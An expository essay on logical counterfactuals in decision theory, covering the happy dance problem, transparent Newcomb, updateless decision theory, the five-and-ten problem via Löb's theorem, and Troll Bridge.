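In the comments, a reader objected that an updateless agent, one that chooses a policy without first taking its observations into account, would presumably never dance, so it shouldn't expect to dance with probability 0.8. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. One of the replies he considers in *The Happy Dance Problem* is that a more extreme version of the example survives the objection. If the agent is certain that it will dance, dancing looks best and it dances, so its belief is accurate. The same is true of an agent certain that it won't dance. We could tell the agent to pick whichever of these consistent sets of beliefs has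 the better result, but it would then have to compare what would happen under each, and a single set of probabilities for money and dancing doesn't contain that comparison.

Another method keeps the probability of receiving money fixed and sets the probability of dancing given money to 1 for one policy and 0 for the other. This gives the correct values, $450 and $500. But the method fails if someone predicts whether the agent would dance on receiving money, and gives it money only if the prediction is yes. Committing to dance then makes the money more likely, but the method holds the probability of money at 0.5 under either policy.

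Demski concludes that the probabilities of money and dancing don't contain enough information to tell these two problems apart. The two problems below fill out his numbers to illustrate this. In both, an agent gets money and dances with probability 0.4, gets money and doesn't dance with probability 0.1, and gets no money with probability 0.5. The problems differ only in what the agents that get nothing would have done.

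| | Would dance on getting money | Would not dance on getting money |
|---|---|---|
| Money, in both problems | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, if luck decides | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| No money, if a predictor decides | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the money is given at random, half of each group gets it, and not dancing is worth more. If the predictor decides, 80% of the would-be dancers and 20% of the others get money, so dancing is worth 0.8 × $900 = $720 and not dancing is worth 0.2 × $1,000 = $200. To choose well, the agent needs the numbers in the "no money" rows, which are probabilities for input counterfactuals whose condition is false.

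Demski therefore adds a basic kind of conditional to the agent's beliefs to represent what its code does on different inputs. For example, M □→ H means "if it got money, it would dance." This conditional is true or false whether or not the money arrives, so conditioning on it removes outcomes from both halves of the table. If it is true and the money does arrive, the agent dances. Demski notes that these counterfactuals go from inputs to acts, while the usual ones in decision theory go from acts the agent didn't take to their consequences.

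Wei Dai, whose decision theory Demski was trying to make precise, asked in the comments why the new symbol was necessary. He would have written S('M') = 'H', where S is the agent's code and the quotation marks show that 'M' and 'H' are input and output strings. The predictor would link that equation to the money, because part of its computation analyses S. Dai said he was guessing that a correct theory of reasoning under mathematical uncertainty would conclude this. Demski had also admitted that he didn't know where an agent's beliefs about the link should come from, which left his counterfactuals "almost as mysterious" as a list of probabilities for every policy.

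Another commenter proposed a causal model in which money influences the agent and a policy changes how the agent responds. Demski pointed out that an ordinary intervention can't represent a change of policy, because it sets the agent's act to a single value, whereas a policy may require different acts in different circumstances. We could instead replace the agent's whole equation and leave the equation for money unchanged, which gives the right answer when luck determines the money. When a predictor determines it, we also have to specify that replacing the agent's equation changes what happens inside the predictor. The commenter called this step "magical", and Demski agreed that it was needed.

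### Boxes the agent can see into

In the happy dance problem, the agent could receive either input. A predictor that never errs can make one of the inputs impossible, as in a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher discussed in his book *Good and Real* (2006). A small transparent box holds $1,000, and a large transparent box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent looks at both and then takes either the large box alone or both boxes. Beforehand, a perfect predictor worked out what the agent would do if it saw the large box full, and filled that box only if the agent would then take it alone.

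There are two possible inputs and two possible outputs, which makes four policies.

| On "full" | On "empty" | What the agent sees | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| large box alone | large box alone | full | $1,000,000 |
| large box alone | both | full | $1,000,000 |
| both | large box alone | empty | $0 |
| both | both | empty | $1,000 |

Whatever its policy, an agent sees only one of the two inputs. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the large one full never sees it full, but its program still has an output for that input, and the predictor acted on that output. An agent that would take only the large box on seeing it full never sees it empty, but in this case nothing depends on its output for the unseen input.

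Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes when the large one is full, because the million is already there and nothing the agent does can remove it. This is hard to dispute if the agent does face a full box, but any agent who accepts this reasoning will find the large box empty. Defenders of the theory can say that the predictor rewards irrationality. Critics can say that advice about a full box is of little use if nobody who follows it can face one.

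The best policy also depends on which input the predictor checks. In the later essay *Coherent Care*, Demski describes an agent facing an empty large box and says that updateless decision theory would leave the small box behind, because agents who would do that find the large box full. A commenter objected that the predictor in the example checks the response to a full box, so an agent facing an empty one should take both. The table supports the objection, since the output on "empty" doesn't affect the predictor there. If the predictor checked the response to "empty" instead, the agent could do better than any row of the table by taking only the large box on "empty" and both boxes on "full". It would then see a full box and leave with $1,001,000.

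### Impossible situations and impossible inputs

In *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018), Chris Leong examined how a perfect predictor can ask what an agent would do in a situation the agent can't be in. His example was Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver who predicts perfectly finds a hitchhiker stranded in the desert and will take them to town only if they would pay $50 once there. A hitchhiker who never pays therefore never reaches town, so the antecedent of "if this hitchhiker were in town, they would not pay" contradicts the description of the problem. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so we could also prove that the hitchhiker would pay.

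One possible solution is to imagine that the driver very occasionally makes a mistake, for instance by giving anybody a lift when a random number between 1 and 10,000 is 1. A hitchhiker who never pays can then reach town, and we can ask what they do there. This resembles looking for the nearest possible world in which the antecedent holds. Leong objects that an agent may behave differently with perfect and imperfect predictors. The method would give the wrong prediction for a hitchhiker who would pay a perfect driver but refuse to pay one with even a tiny error rate.

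Leong's own solution separates a situation from the input that represents it. He argues that we can't sensibly say what an agent would do in an impossible situation, but we can say what it would do given an input that represents one. The program of a hitchhiker who never pays can receive the string "you are in town" like any other string, and it returns "don't pay". The string is false, but running the program on it involves no contradiction.

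The formal version has two stages. A fixed procedure turns each possible series of observations into a number, which labels a description of a situation:

- 1 for waiting in the desert
- 2 for arriving in town
- 3 for being left behind.

The decision program receives only the number. To find out what a hitchhiker who never pays would do in town, we take the observations a paying hitchhiker would make on arrival, convert them to the number 2, and run the never-paying hitchhiker's program on 2. Leong defines a perfect predictor as one that correctly predicts this output. His later *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) uses the same definition for the transparent boxes, together with a method of erasing some of what the agent knows.

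On this definition, "the agent would take both on seeing a full box" is an input counterfactual like the one about the traffic program on green, even when no full box could ever appear. However, the result depends on which string we choose. If an agent could arrive in town in the morning or in the evening, and its program pays only in the evening, then "in town" is too vague an input. Leong therefore says that the problem description must then include the details of what the agent observes. He also suggests extending the method to suppositions like "the 1,000th digit of pi is even". A program can receive that string whether or not the statement is true, but Leong concedes that this gives little idea of how to solve such problems in general.

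### Reasoning from a false input

A lookup table that pairs "full" with "both" handles the impossible input without trouble, because it draws no conclusions from it. A program that does draw conclusions can go wrong. Suppose the program knows the rules and its own text, the text does in fact return "both" on "full", and the program treats its input as a true report about the world. On receiving "full", it can reason as follows:

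1. The large box is full.
2. The predictor fills the large box only if A(full) = "large box alone".
3. So A(full) = "large box alone".
4. But according to the text, A(full) = "both".

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other. From this contradiction, the program could prove both that taking both boxes would bring it $1,001,000 and that doing so would bring it nothing. If it acts on whichever it proves first, its output depends on the order in which it searches for proofs. The predictor uses this output to decide whether to fill the box, so an arbitrary feature of the search could determine whether the box contains a million dollars. Agents that choose by looking for proofs about their own actions have related problems even on inputs they do receive.

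The mistake is in step 1. The program received the string "full", but it would receive the same string if the predictor were running it to see how it responds. In *Coherent Care*, Demski proposes that the agent believe only "I see what appears to be a full box". The agent can then conclude that either the box is full or the predictor is running its program. Since its code returns "both", it can infer without contradiction that it is in the predictor's test.

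Demski uses the example to distinguish two standards for a fair decision problem, both of which require the agent's beliefs to match what happens. Under the stricter standard, the agent must have accurate beliefs every time someone consults its program, even in a test. A predictor that was only imagining a full box would violate this standard by telling the program that the box is full. The looser standard lets the predictor test the program on observations that never occur. Demski prefers the looser standard, at least provisionally, because it is more general. Under the stricter one, he points out, a test could change the problem even if the predictor never used the result, because the agent would have to allow for the possibility that it was in that test.

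A predictor might not need to run the program. Leong notes in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that it could work out the agent's choice by general reasoning, without a complete simulation. Then the program never runs on "full", and nobody has a false belief about a box. But the prediction must still match what the program would return on that input. If the program was written to assume that its inputs are true, that output would be poorly determined, so its designer has a reason to make it handle false inputs even if it will never receive one.

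### Choosing a whole map

A designer who takes this seriously will want to specify a program's output on every input, whether or not it can arrive. In 2009, Wei Dai proposed a theory on these lines in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which others came to call updateless decision theory. Dai treats the world as a program that calls the agent's program as a subroutine. Counterfactual mugging becomes something like this, with the agent starting out with $100:

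```
def world(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "tails" and A("tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "heads" and predict(A, "tails") == "pay":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

The string "tails" appears in both branches. The world calls A on it if the coin lands tails, and the predictor analyses A on it if the coin lands heads. When the agent receives "tails", it still gives each branch its original weight of one half and looks for the output on "tails" with the best average over both. Paying leaves $0 if the coin lands tails and $10,100 if it lands heads, an average of $5,050. Refusing leaves $100 in both branches, so paying is better on average by Nesov's $4,950.

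The predictor need not be perfect. If it is right with probability q whichever policy the agent has, paying is better on average by $5,000 × (2q − 1) − $50, which is positive when q is above 0.505.

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, sets out two versions of the theory formally. In both, a utility function U gives a value to each possible history E of the programs the agent cares about. The first version waits for an input X and then picks the output Y with the highest value of

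EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum runs over all the histories. M, which Dai calls a mathematical intuition, gives the probability that E would be the history if the algorithm were to return Y on X.

Choosing one output at a time makes it hard to coordinate outputs on different inputs. Suppose two copies of one program run in separate rooms. One receives "1" and the other "2", each must return "A" or "B", and they win a prize only if their answers differ. The copy that receives "1" can't tell which answer is better unless it knows what the program returns on "2", and the other copy has the same problem. We could give the program an intuition that if one copy returns "A", the other returns "B", but this amounts to putting the solution in by hand.

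In the improved version, also Dai's, the agent chooses a complete map f from inputs to outputs. Before looking at its input, it finds the map with the highest value of

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

and then returns whatever that map assigns to the input it received. For the two rooms, the best maps are "A on 1, B on 2" and the reverse. If both copies break the tie in the same way, they win. For the transparent boxes, the candidates are the four rows of the table above, and the agent can choose either of the first two. Because the calculation never takes "full" as a premise, the four-step argument doesn't get started. Leong observes that the maps in this theory include outputs for observations that it would be contradictory for the agent to make.

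This method would be practical only for tiny problems. With m possible inputs and n possible outputs there are nᵐ maps, so a program that receives 20 bits and answers yes or no has 2 to the power of 1,048,576 maps to compare. Dai uses brute-force search in the first version only for simplicity, and says a real system would need something cleverer.

The theory also needs a prior, the weights that the agent gives to possible worlds before it observes anything, and the decision problem doesn't supply one. In *Coherent Care*, Demski counts this as a real drawback of the theory, since causal decision theory needs only the agent's present beliefs, including its beliefs about causes. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* shows how much can depend on the prior by inventing a second predictor, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to agents that would refuse to pay Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega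 with probability p and Omega otherwise. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p), and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. An agent that ignores No-mega because Omega has appeared is updating on its observations, and by the same reasoning it could ignore the heads branch and keep its $100.

The largest assumption is M. If a finished program always halts, A(tails) has one value, which someone can find by running the program. But to compare maps, the agent needs to know what would happen if its algorithm implemented each of them, and a deterministic program implements only one. For every other map, M has to work out the consequences of an assumption that contradicts the program. Dai doesn't explain how M would do this, and describes reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem. Comparing input-output maps therefore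 relies on output counterfactuals, even though each entry in a map looks like an unproblematic input counterfactual.

Demski makes a similar criticism in his comments on *The Happy Dance Problem*. He says the theory becomes simple and well defined if we assume a basic object called the policy, with known probabilistic connections to everything else. But this assumption gives the agent all the counterfactuals it needs without explaining where they come from. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why anyone should suppose a mathematical falsehood. An agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who chooses a certain act in this problem. This is an ordinary possibility, since such agents could exist. It avoids the contradiction by allowing the agent to have had a different program, so it doesn't help an agent that holds its program's text fixed and can prove from it which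 map it computes.

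## A program that reasons about its own output

An agent that knows its own source code and how the world works could try to prove what would follow from each possible output. It can write "If the agent took act a, it would get payoff u" as the implication A() = a → U() = u, where A() is the agent's output, U() is its payoff, and the arrow is the material conditional. The agent looks for a proof of such an implication for each act, and takes the act with the highest payoff.

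Requiring a proof rules out the vacuous truths that arose with the traffic program, but it may not rule them out for a program with no input. The traffic program's text doesn't determine which colour arrives, so nobody can prove "green implies stop" from it. When a program has no input, its text determines its output. An agent of this kind that reads its own text may therefore be able to prove that it won't take some act. It can then prove that the act implies any consequence at all, whether or not the act would really have that consequence.

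### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about the money. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that face agents who are part of the world they reason about, gives a version with two short programs:

```
A:  spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)"
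    where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise, return 10

U:  if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

Each program can refer to the other's text and to its own through a standard programming trick called quining. The agent takes the $5 only if it proves that the $5 pays more, and otherwise takes the $10 by default. If the search for a proof goes on long enough, the agent always finds one and takes the $5, even though the $5 pays less. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

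### Löb's theorem

Suppose the agent looks for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so PA can express statements about what a program returns and about what PA itself proves. Let □P mean "PA proves P".

One might expect PA to prove □P → P for every sentence P, since this says only that P is true if PA proves it. Löb's theorem rules that out:

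If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

If PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P", then it can prove P. For example, if PA could prove "if PA proves that 1 = 2, then 1 = 2", it could also prove that 1 = 2. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove that it will never prove 1 = 2. This means it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about provability, which *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of a logic textbook, lists as the Hilbert-Bernays-Löb conditions:

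- **Proofs can be checked.** If PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- **Proofs can be combined.** PA proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q.
- **PA knows that proofs can be checked.** PA proves □P → □□P.

It also uses a sentence L that PA proves to be equivalent to □L → P. Roughly, L means "if PA proves this very sentence, then P". Now suppose PA proves □P → P. It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose □L. Since proofs can be checked, □□L as well.
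2. L is equivalent to □L → P, so □L gives □(□L → P). Combining this with □□L gives □P.
3. We are supposing that PA proves □P → P, so P follows.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that □L → P. But that is equivalent to L, so PA has proved L.
5. PA can check that proof, so it proves □L. With □L → P, it proves P.

### How the agent comes to take $5

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing". The argument that the agent can prove P goes like this:

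1. Suppose PA proves P. If the search is long enough, the agent finds the proof, with x = 5 and y = 0.
2. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent returns 5.
3. U then returns 5, so the half of P about the $5 is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the half of P about the $10 is vacuously true.
5. So if PA proves P, then P is true. This reasoning uses only the texts of the two programs, which PA can analyse, so PA proves □P → P.
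6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

*Embedded Agency* calls the proof of P spurious, though it contains no mistake. PA can also prove, from the text of U, that if the agent takes the $10 it gets $10. The two results would contradict each other only if the agent took the $10, and it doesn't. The agent won't be corrected by experience either, because it expected to get $5 from taking the $5 and it did.

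Step 1 requires a proof short enough for the agent to find, but Löb's theorem guarantees only that a proof of some length exists. Critch (2016) closed this gap in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* by proving a version of the theorem for systems with limited time and memory. So agents that can't search forever can have this problem too.

Many people find the derivation hard to believe at first. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* sets it out in numbered formulas and still doubts that it is valid. The agent can't prove in the same way that the $5 brings nothing, because its code treats the two options differently. It returns 5 as soon as it finds a proof favouring 5, but returns 10 only when the search finds no such proof. A proof favouring 10 wouldn't trigger any action, so it couldn't make itself true. If the programmer swapped the two numbers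 in the agent's code, the same reasoning would make the agent take the $10.

An agent could instead accept a proof in favour of either act, and try short proofs before long ones. That works here because the true payoffs follow from the text of U in a line or two. It may fail if we replace U with a long, convoluted program that has the same payoffs. A proof of the true payoffs would then have to cover all of that code, while the spurious proof could leave most of it out, so the spurious proof may well be shorter.

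Vladimir Slepnev gave an early example of the problem in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, where he credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing it first. Slepnev's agent receives a proof from outside, checks whether it is a valid proof that some act is best, and if so takes that act. A malicious supplier can send a spurious proof in favour of a bad act, and the proof will pass the check because it is valid.

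People also make strange predictions about acts they know they won't take. Someone about to pick up the $10 might think, "If I took the $5, I'd have to be blind." *Embedded Agency* points out that this is harmless, because the strange prediction is about the worse act and the person still takes the $10. The formal agent makes its strange prediction about the better act, and has no way of discovering that it should have taken that act.

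### Searching for the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, discuss a different proof-searching algorithm, a version of updateless decision theory. They intend it as a definition of "the best available act" and not as something to run, so they allow it a halting oracle. This is an imaginary device that always knows whether a given program halts, and therefore whether a given sentence has a proof. The algorithm takes two program texts, E for the environment and A for the agent under analysis:

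```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each act a:
            if PA proves "A() = a → E() = o", return a
    return the first act on the list
```

The algorithm works without being given the agent's location in the environment. If E calls A in several places, or contains a disguised copy of it, a proof about E() has to account for all of them.

But Soares and Fallenstein show that the algorithm can fail on a very easy problem. The acts High, Med and Low bring outcomes of 3, 2 and 1, respectively. The agent under analysis is a program that always returns Low, and the algorithm should identify High as the best act available to it. The algorithm begins with outcome 3 and checks, for each act, whether PA proves that the act would bring 3.

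| Act | What the environment pays for it | Does PA prove "if the program returns this, the outcome is 3"? |
|---|---|---|
| High | 3 | Yes, from the text of the environment, and also vacuously |
| Med | 2 | Yes, vacuously, since the program provably doesn't return Med |
| Low | 1 | No, since the program returns Low and the outcome is 1 |

If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med. If it considers High first, it gives the right answer, but only because of the order of the list.

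The error goes away when the program under analysis is the algorithm itself, so that A() = UDT(E, A). (A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that one can write such a program.) Suppose PA proved that this program doesn't return some act a. PA would then prove, vacuously, that if the program returns a, the best outcome on the list follows. The algorithm checks that outcome first, so when it reached a it would return a, and PA would have proved something false. The only way to avoid this is for the algorithm to return an earlier act b, for which PA also proves that the best outcome follows. The implication about b then has a true antecedent, so the agent does get the best outcome. Therefore, either the agent gets the best outcome, or PA can't prove of any act that the agent won't take it, in which case no implication is provable merely because the agent won't take the act.

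Both possibilities can occur in the five-and-ten problem. If the algorithm considers the $10 bill first, it finds a proof that taking it brings $10, and takes it. PA can also prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, and hence that taking the $5 would bring $10, but the algorithm stops before looking for that proof. If it considers the $5 bill first, it looks for a proof in PA that taking the $5 would bring $10. There can be no such proof, because the agent would then take the $5 and get only $5. So it moves on to the $10 bill. The program that always returns Low doesn't react to proofs about itself, so nothing prevents PA from proving that it won't return Med.

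The result rests on several assumptions:

- **PA is trustworthy.** Soares and Fallenstein appeal to its consistency. A similar argument by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen assumes soundness, which is the stronger claim that everything PA proves is true. The agent can't prove either of these in PA.
- **The agent has a halting oracle.** Otherwise it couldn't conclude that a proof doesn't exist and move on.
- **There are proofs to find.** The algorithm gets the best outcome that PA can prove an act would bring. This may not be much if chance plays a part, or if other agents are themselves trying to prove things about what it will do.

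It also covers only an agent reasoning about itself. We often ask what would have been best for another program to return, and the algorithm answers this unreliably. Soares and Fallenstein find this troubling, and doubt whether logical implication is the right way to understand counterpossibles. In other words, the algorithm can choose well for itself without a correct account of what "if the program had returned Med" means.

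### Keeping the agent from knowing its choice

In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out what an agent must know about itself for a spurious proof to arise. For each act, his agent tries possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one that PA proves the act would bring. It then takes the act with the highest recorded payoff. If PA proves that the agent won't take the $10, every payoff for the $10 is provable, and the agent records whichever one it tries first. An agent that knows its own search order can work this out in advance, as the argument from Löb's theorem requires.

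His theorem can be used to calculate what such an agent will do. For the two bills, it implies that an agent that breaks ties in favor of the $10 takes the $5 exactly when the first payoff it tries for the $10 bill is lower than both $5 and the first payoff it tries for the $5 bill.

| First payoff tried for the $10 bill | $0 tried first for the $5 bill | $5 tried first for the $5 bill | $10 tried first for the $5 bill |
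|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | takes $10 | takes $5 | takes $5 |
| $5 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |
| $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 | takes $10 |

An agent that doesn't know the payoffs beforehand can protect itself by trying the highest possible payoff first for every act. If there is no highest payoff, it can start with a symbol for infinity. If PA proved that the agent won't take some act, the agent would record infinity for that act and then take an act with infinity recorded. This can't happen if PA is sound, so there is no such proof. Benson-Tilsen concludes that no other search order guarantees the best result for agents of this kind.

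Vladimir Nesov had already proposed a more direct rule, known in the field as playing chicken with the universe. The agent first checks, for each act, whether PA proves that the agent won't take it. If PA does, the agent takes that act immediately. If PA is sound, this never happens, because taking the act would make one of PA's theorems false. Having the rule in the agent's code is therefore enough to ensure that no such proof exists.

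Benson-Tilsen isn't happy with this rule, because the agent seems to be deliberately sabotaging its knowledge of itself, and it isn't clear that an agent able to edit its own code would keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over easily to agents that use probabilities. The obvious counterpart is to take any act that has probability 0, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical sentences, this may only raise the probability to something infinitesimal. Still, he takes his result as slight evidence that agents who see all the logical consequences of their beliefs may need such a rule.

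An agent that uses probabilities compares acts by the payoff it expects given each one. If it is certain that it won't take an act, its expectation given that act is 0/0, which is undefined. A common suggestion is that no real agent is ever certain, because its hardware might fail. In response, *Embedded Agency* gives the example of an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, which would also cause it many other problems. The expected payoff of going right is now defined, but it is really the payoff of having damaged circuits, so an agent that always goes left for this reason is making a mistake. Uncertainty about the situation doesn't help much either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about what happens within that 95%.

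A better method is to make the agent occasionally choose at random among all its actions, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. An agent that repeatedly faces the two bills will sometimes take each one, and will learn that taking the $10 bill brings $10. The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. Otherwise it could treat the exploration rounds as a special case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds. One way to keep exploration unpredictable is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is close to Nesov's rule.

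But exploration shows only what happens when the agent does something unexpectedly. Suppose the agent is applying for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. The interviewer might not predict a rare, random theft, or might overlook it as a freak event, so an agent that explores could learn that stealing is profitable. The interviewer wouldn't hire an agent whose code makes it steal on purpose. "If I stole" could refer to either kind of theft, but exploration gives the agent data only on the random kind.

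### Troll Bridge

The Troll Bridge problem challenges these repairs. Demski, who has written about it at length, credits the result to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a stream. It can wade through, which is unpleasant but safe, or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason. For an agent that relies on proofs in PA, the reason counts as dumb if PA is inconsistent.

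| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Cross the bridge | +10 | −10 |
| Wade | 0 | 0 |

In a slightly simplified version, the agent crosses if it finds a proof that crossing would bring +10, and otherwise wades. This agent can prove that crossing would bring −10:

1. Suppose PA proves that crossing brings −10, and suppose the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has a proof that crossing brings +10. The payoff can't be both, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
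3. But the agent did cross, after a search that came to an end. PA can check any finished computation, so PA also proves that the agent crosses.
4. So PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
5. This shows that if PA proves that crossing brings −10, then crossing does bring −10. PA can follow the argument itself, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that crossing brings −10.

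The agent wades instead of crossing the bridge. Refusing to cross is reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, since it would have to prove PA consistent to know that the bridge was safe. Demski objects to the agent's reasoning. It should be unsure what would happen if it crossed, but it is certain that the bridge would explode, as if walking onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

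One reader thought the reasoning looked sane when paraphrased. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is safe, which means it has proved that PA is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the bridge blows up. Demski accepted this paraphrase and agreed that it isn't obviously wrong, but replied with a comparison to chess. To judge a move, a player has to work out what would follow from it, without first assuming that only a mad player would make it. A player who starts from that assumption will expect the rest of the game to go badly too, and may avoid a good move only because they always avoid it. This seems right to me as a description of what we want from output counterfactuals, though it doesn't tell us how to compute them.

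An agent that weighs probabilities ought to do better. If it is 99% sure that its logic is sound, it could accept a small risk of being blown up. Demski therefore considers an agent that follows these rules:

- If it gives crossing probability 0, it crosses.
- If it gives wading probability 0, it wades.
- Otherwise it takes the act with the higher expected payoff, and wades if there is a tie.

The rules about probability 0 are the probabilistic form of Nesov's rule. In this version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's reason for crossing is that it gave probability 0 to crossing. The agent gives probability 0 to anything it can refute.

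Suppose again that PA proves that crossing brings −10, and that the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, which the proof fixes at −10, against 0 for wading. So it must have crossed because it gave crossing probability 0, and the troll blows up the bridge. Therefore, if PA proves that crossing brings −10, crossing does bring −10, and by Löb's theorem PA proves that it does.

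The agent can't weigh the risk because it calculates conditional probabilities as ratios. Once PA has proved that crossing gives −10, "crossing and some other payoff" has probability 0. "Crossing and −10" is then as probable as crossing, so the probability of −10 given crossing is 1, however confident the agent is in its logic. Changing the payoffs makes no difference. If the payoff for an explosion were only −0.000001, an agent that is 99% sure of its logic should value crossing at about 9.9, but this one would value it at −0.000001 and wade.

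Random exploration also fails if the troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses in order to explore. Punishing exploration may seem like cheating because it hurts any agent that experiments, and Demski agrees that it isn't very interesting in itself. But an agent that learns from experience and never reasons about proofs can get past such a troll if it starts out optimistic, because it crosses on purpose, survives, and becomes more confident. An agent that reasons logically refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs were.

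One could still object that the troll is tailor-made, since Demski has to change what sets it off if we change how the agent breaks ties. He uses the problem to test theories of counterfactuals, and doesn't claim that real agents will often meet problems like it. The agent needs something like Nesov's rule to avoid spurious proofs in problems as simple as the two bills, but in the troll problem that rule makes it refuse to cross a bridge that would have held.

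### Uncertainty about one's own output

Reasoning with probabilities instead of proofs avoids some of the obstacles that Löb's theorem creates. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) studies when an agent will keep its own properties over time. Earlier work on this question considered agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard, which Löb's theorem makes difficult. Stuart Armstrong observed that this obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and the paper sketches positive results for several versions of updateless decision theory that maximise expected utility. But whether an agent would keep its decision rule is a separate question from what would follow if the rule returned something else, and Troll Bridge is a problem for probabilistic agents too.

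The probabilistic agents discussed so far know every logical consequence of their beliefs. A real program can have access to its own source code and still be uncertain what it will return, because it hasn't finished the calculation. Soares and Fallenstein hoped that a theory of this kind of uncertainty would help with counterpossibles, but noted in 2015 that no satisfactory theory existed.

Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is the best-known attempt to supply one. It assigns probabilities to logical sentences by running an imaginary market. The traders are programs that buy and sell bets on sentences, and the price of a bet that pays $1 if a sentence is true serves as that sentence's probability. The prices must be set so that no trader in a certain broad class can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept failing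 to reflect a pattern that a trader could detect, that trader would get rich, so over time the prices come to reflect the pattern, often well before anyone has a proof.

An agent with beliefs like these can be coherently uncertain about its own output. For example, it can give "A() = 10" a probability of 0.7 even though its source code determines the output. Its expectations given either act are then well defined. If it also explores, it can learn from repeated trials how much it gets for taking each bill.

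The agent still has no guarantee about actions it rarely takes. *Embedded Agency* warns that even an agent that doesn't know every logical truth can know its own action in advance, which causes problems. The security guard's problem also remains, since the agent still learns from random thefts. Demski reports that a logical inductor facing Troll Bridge repeatedly may cross safely for a long time, earning +10 each time, then find the proof from Löb's theorem and stop crossing.

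The agent's beliefs could be tied less tightly to what it can prove, so that the proof no longer forces its expectation to −10. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a 2021 essay, Demski grants that this can work but calls it unprincipled. An agent that ignores a proof passes up a guaranteed profit in the betting market. Tightening the connection would improve the agent's beliefs but make its decision worse, and he sees no independent reason to stop tightening at the point where the agent can still cross.

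### Conditional bets without the ratio

Demski's proposal in that essay lies between two positions that he rejects. In one, an agent has beliefs about what its acts would bring without calculating them from anything else. The main constraint is that these beliefs must be right about the act it actually takes. If it believes that crossing would bring +10, and it crosses, then it must get +10 or give up the belief. This agent can cross in Troll Bridge, because a proof that crossing implies −10 needn't change what it thinks crossing would bring. But Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it bets that it will accept and that together are certain to lose it money.

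On the other position, supposing an act just means adding "I take this act" to what one knows and seeing what follows. The two kinds of expectation are then the same, so nobody can exploit a difference between them. But the agents above reasoned this way, and they wouldn't cross the bridge.

He suggests that the two expectations should agree in reality without the agent calculating one from the other. They can then differ under a false supposition, such as one made in the middle of a proof. Take an agent for which both expectations are +10 for crossing and 0 for wading. To apply Löb's theorem, we suppose that PA proves that crossing brings −10. Under this supposition the conditional expectation drops to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at +10. The agent could then cross because crossing looks good, which isn't a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone and the payoff is +10.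 We therefore can't show that crossing would bring −10 if PA proved that it did, and Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Since there is then no proof that crossing is bad, the conditional expectation also stays at +10, and the two expectations agree in reality.

One objection is that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski answers that the troll would then be punishing every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectation. Agents that do decide by conditional expectation don't cross either, so no agent could succeed, and failing would no longer count against an agent.

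Demski hopes that the agent can learn to make the two expectations agree in reality, and he examines how this might happen in a small version of Newcomb's problem. A small box holds $1. A large box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only the large box, and is empty otherwise. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take only the large box or both boxes. The market contains two hypotheses about how much each act would earn.

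| Hypothesis | Large box alone | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The contents don't depend on the choice | $5 | $6 |
| The contents match the choice | $10 | $1 |

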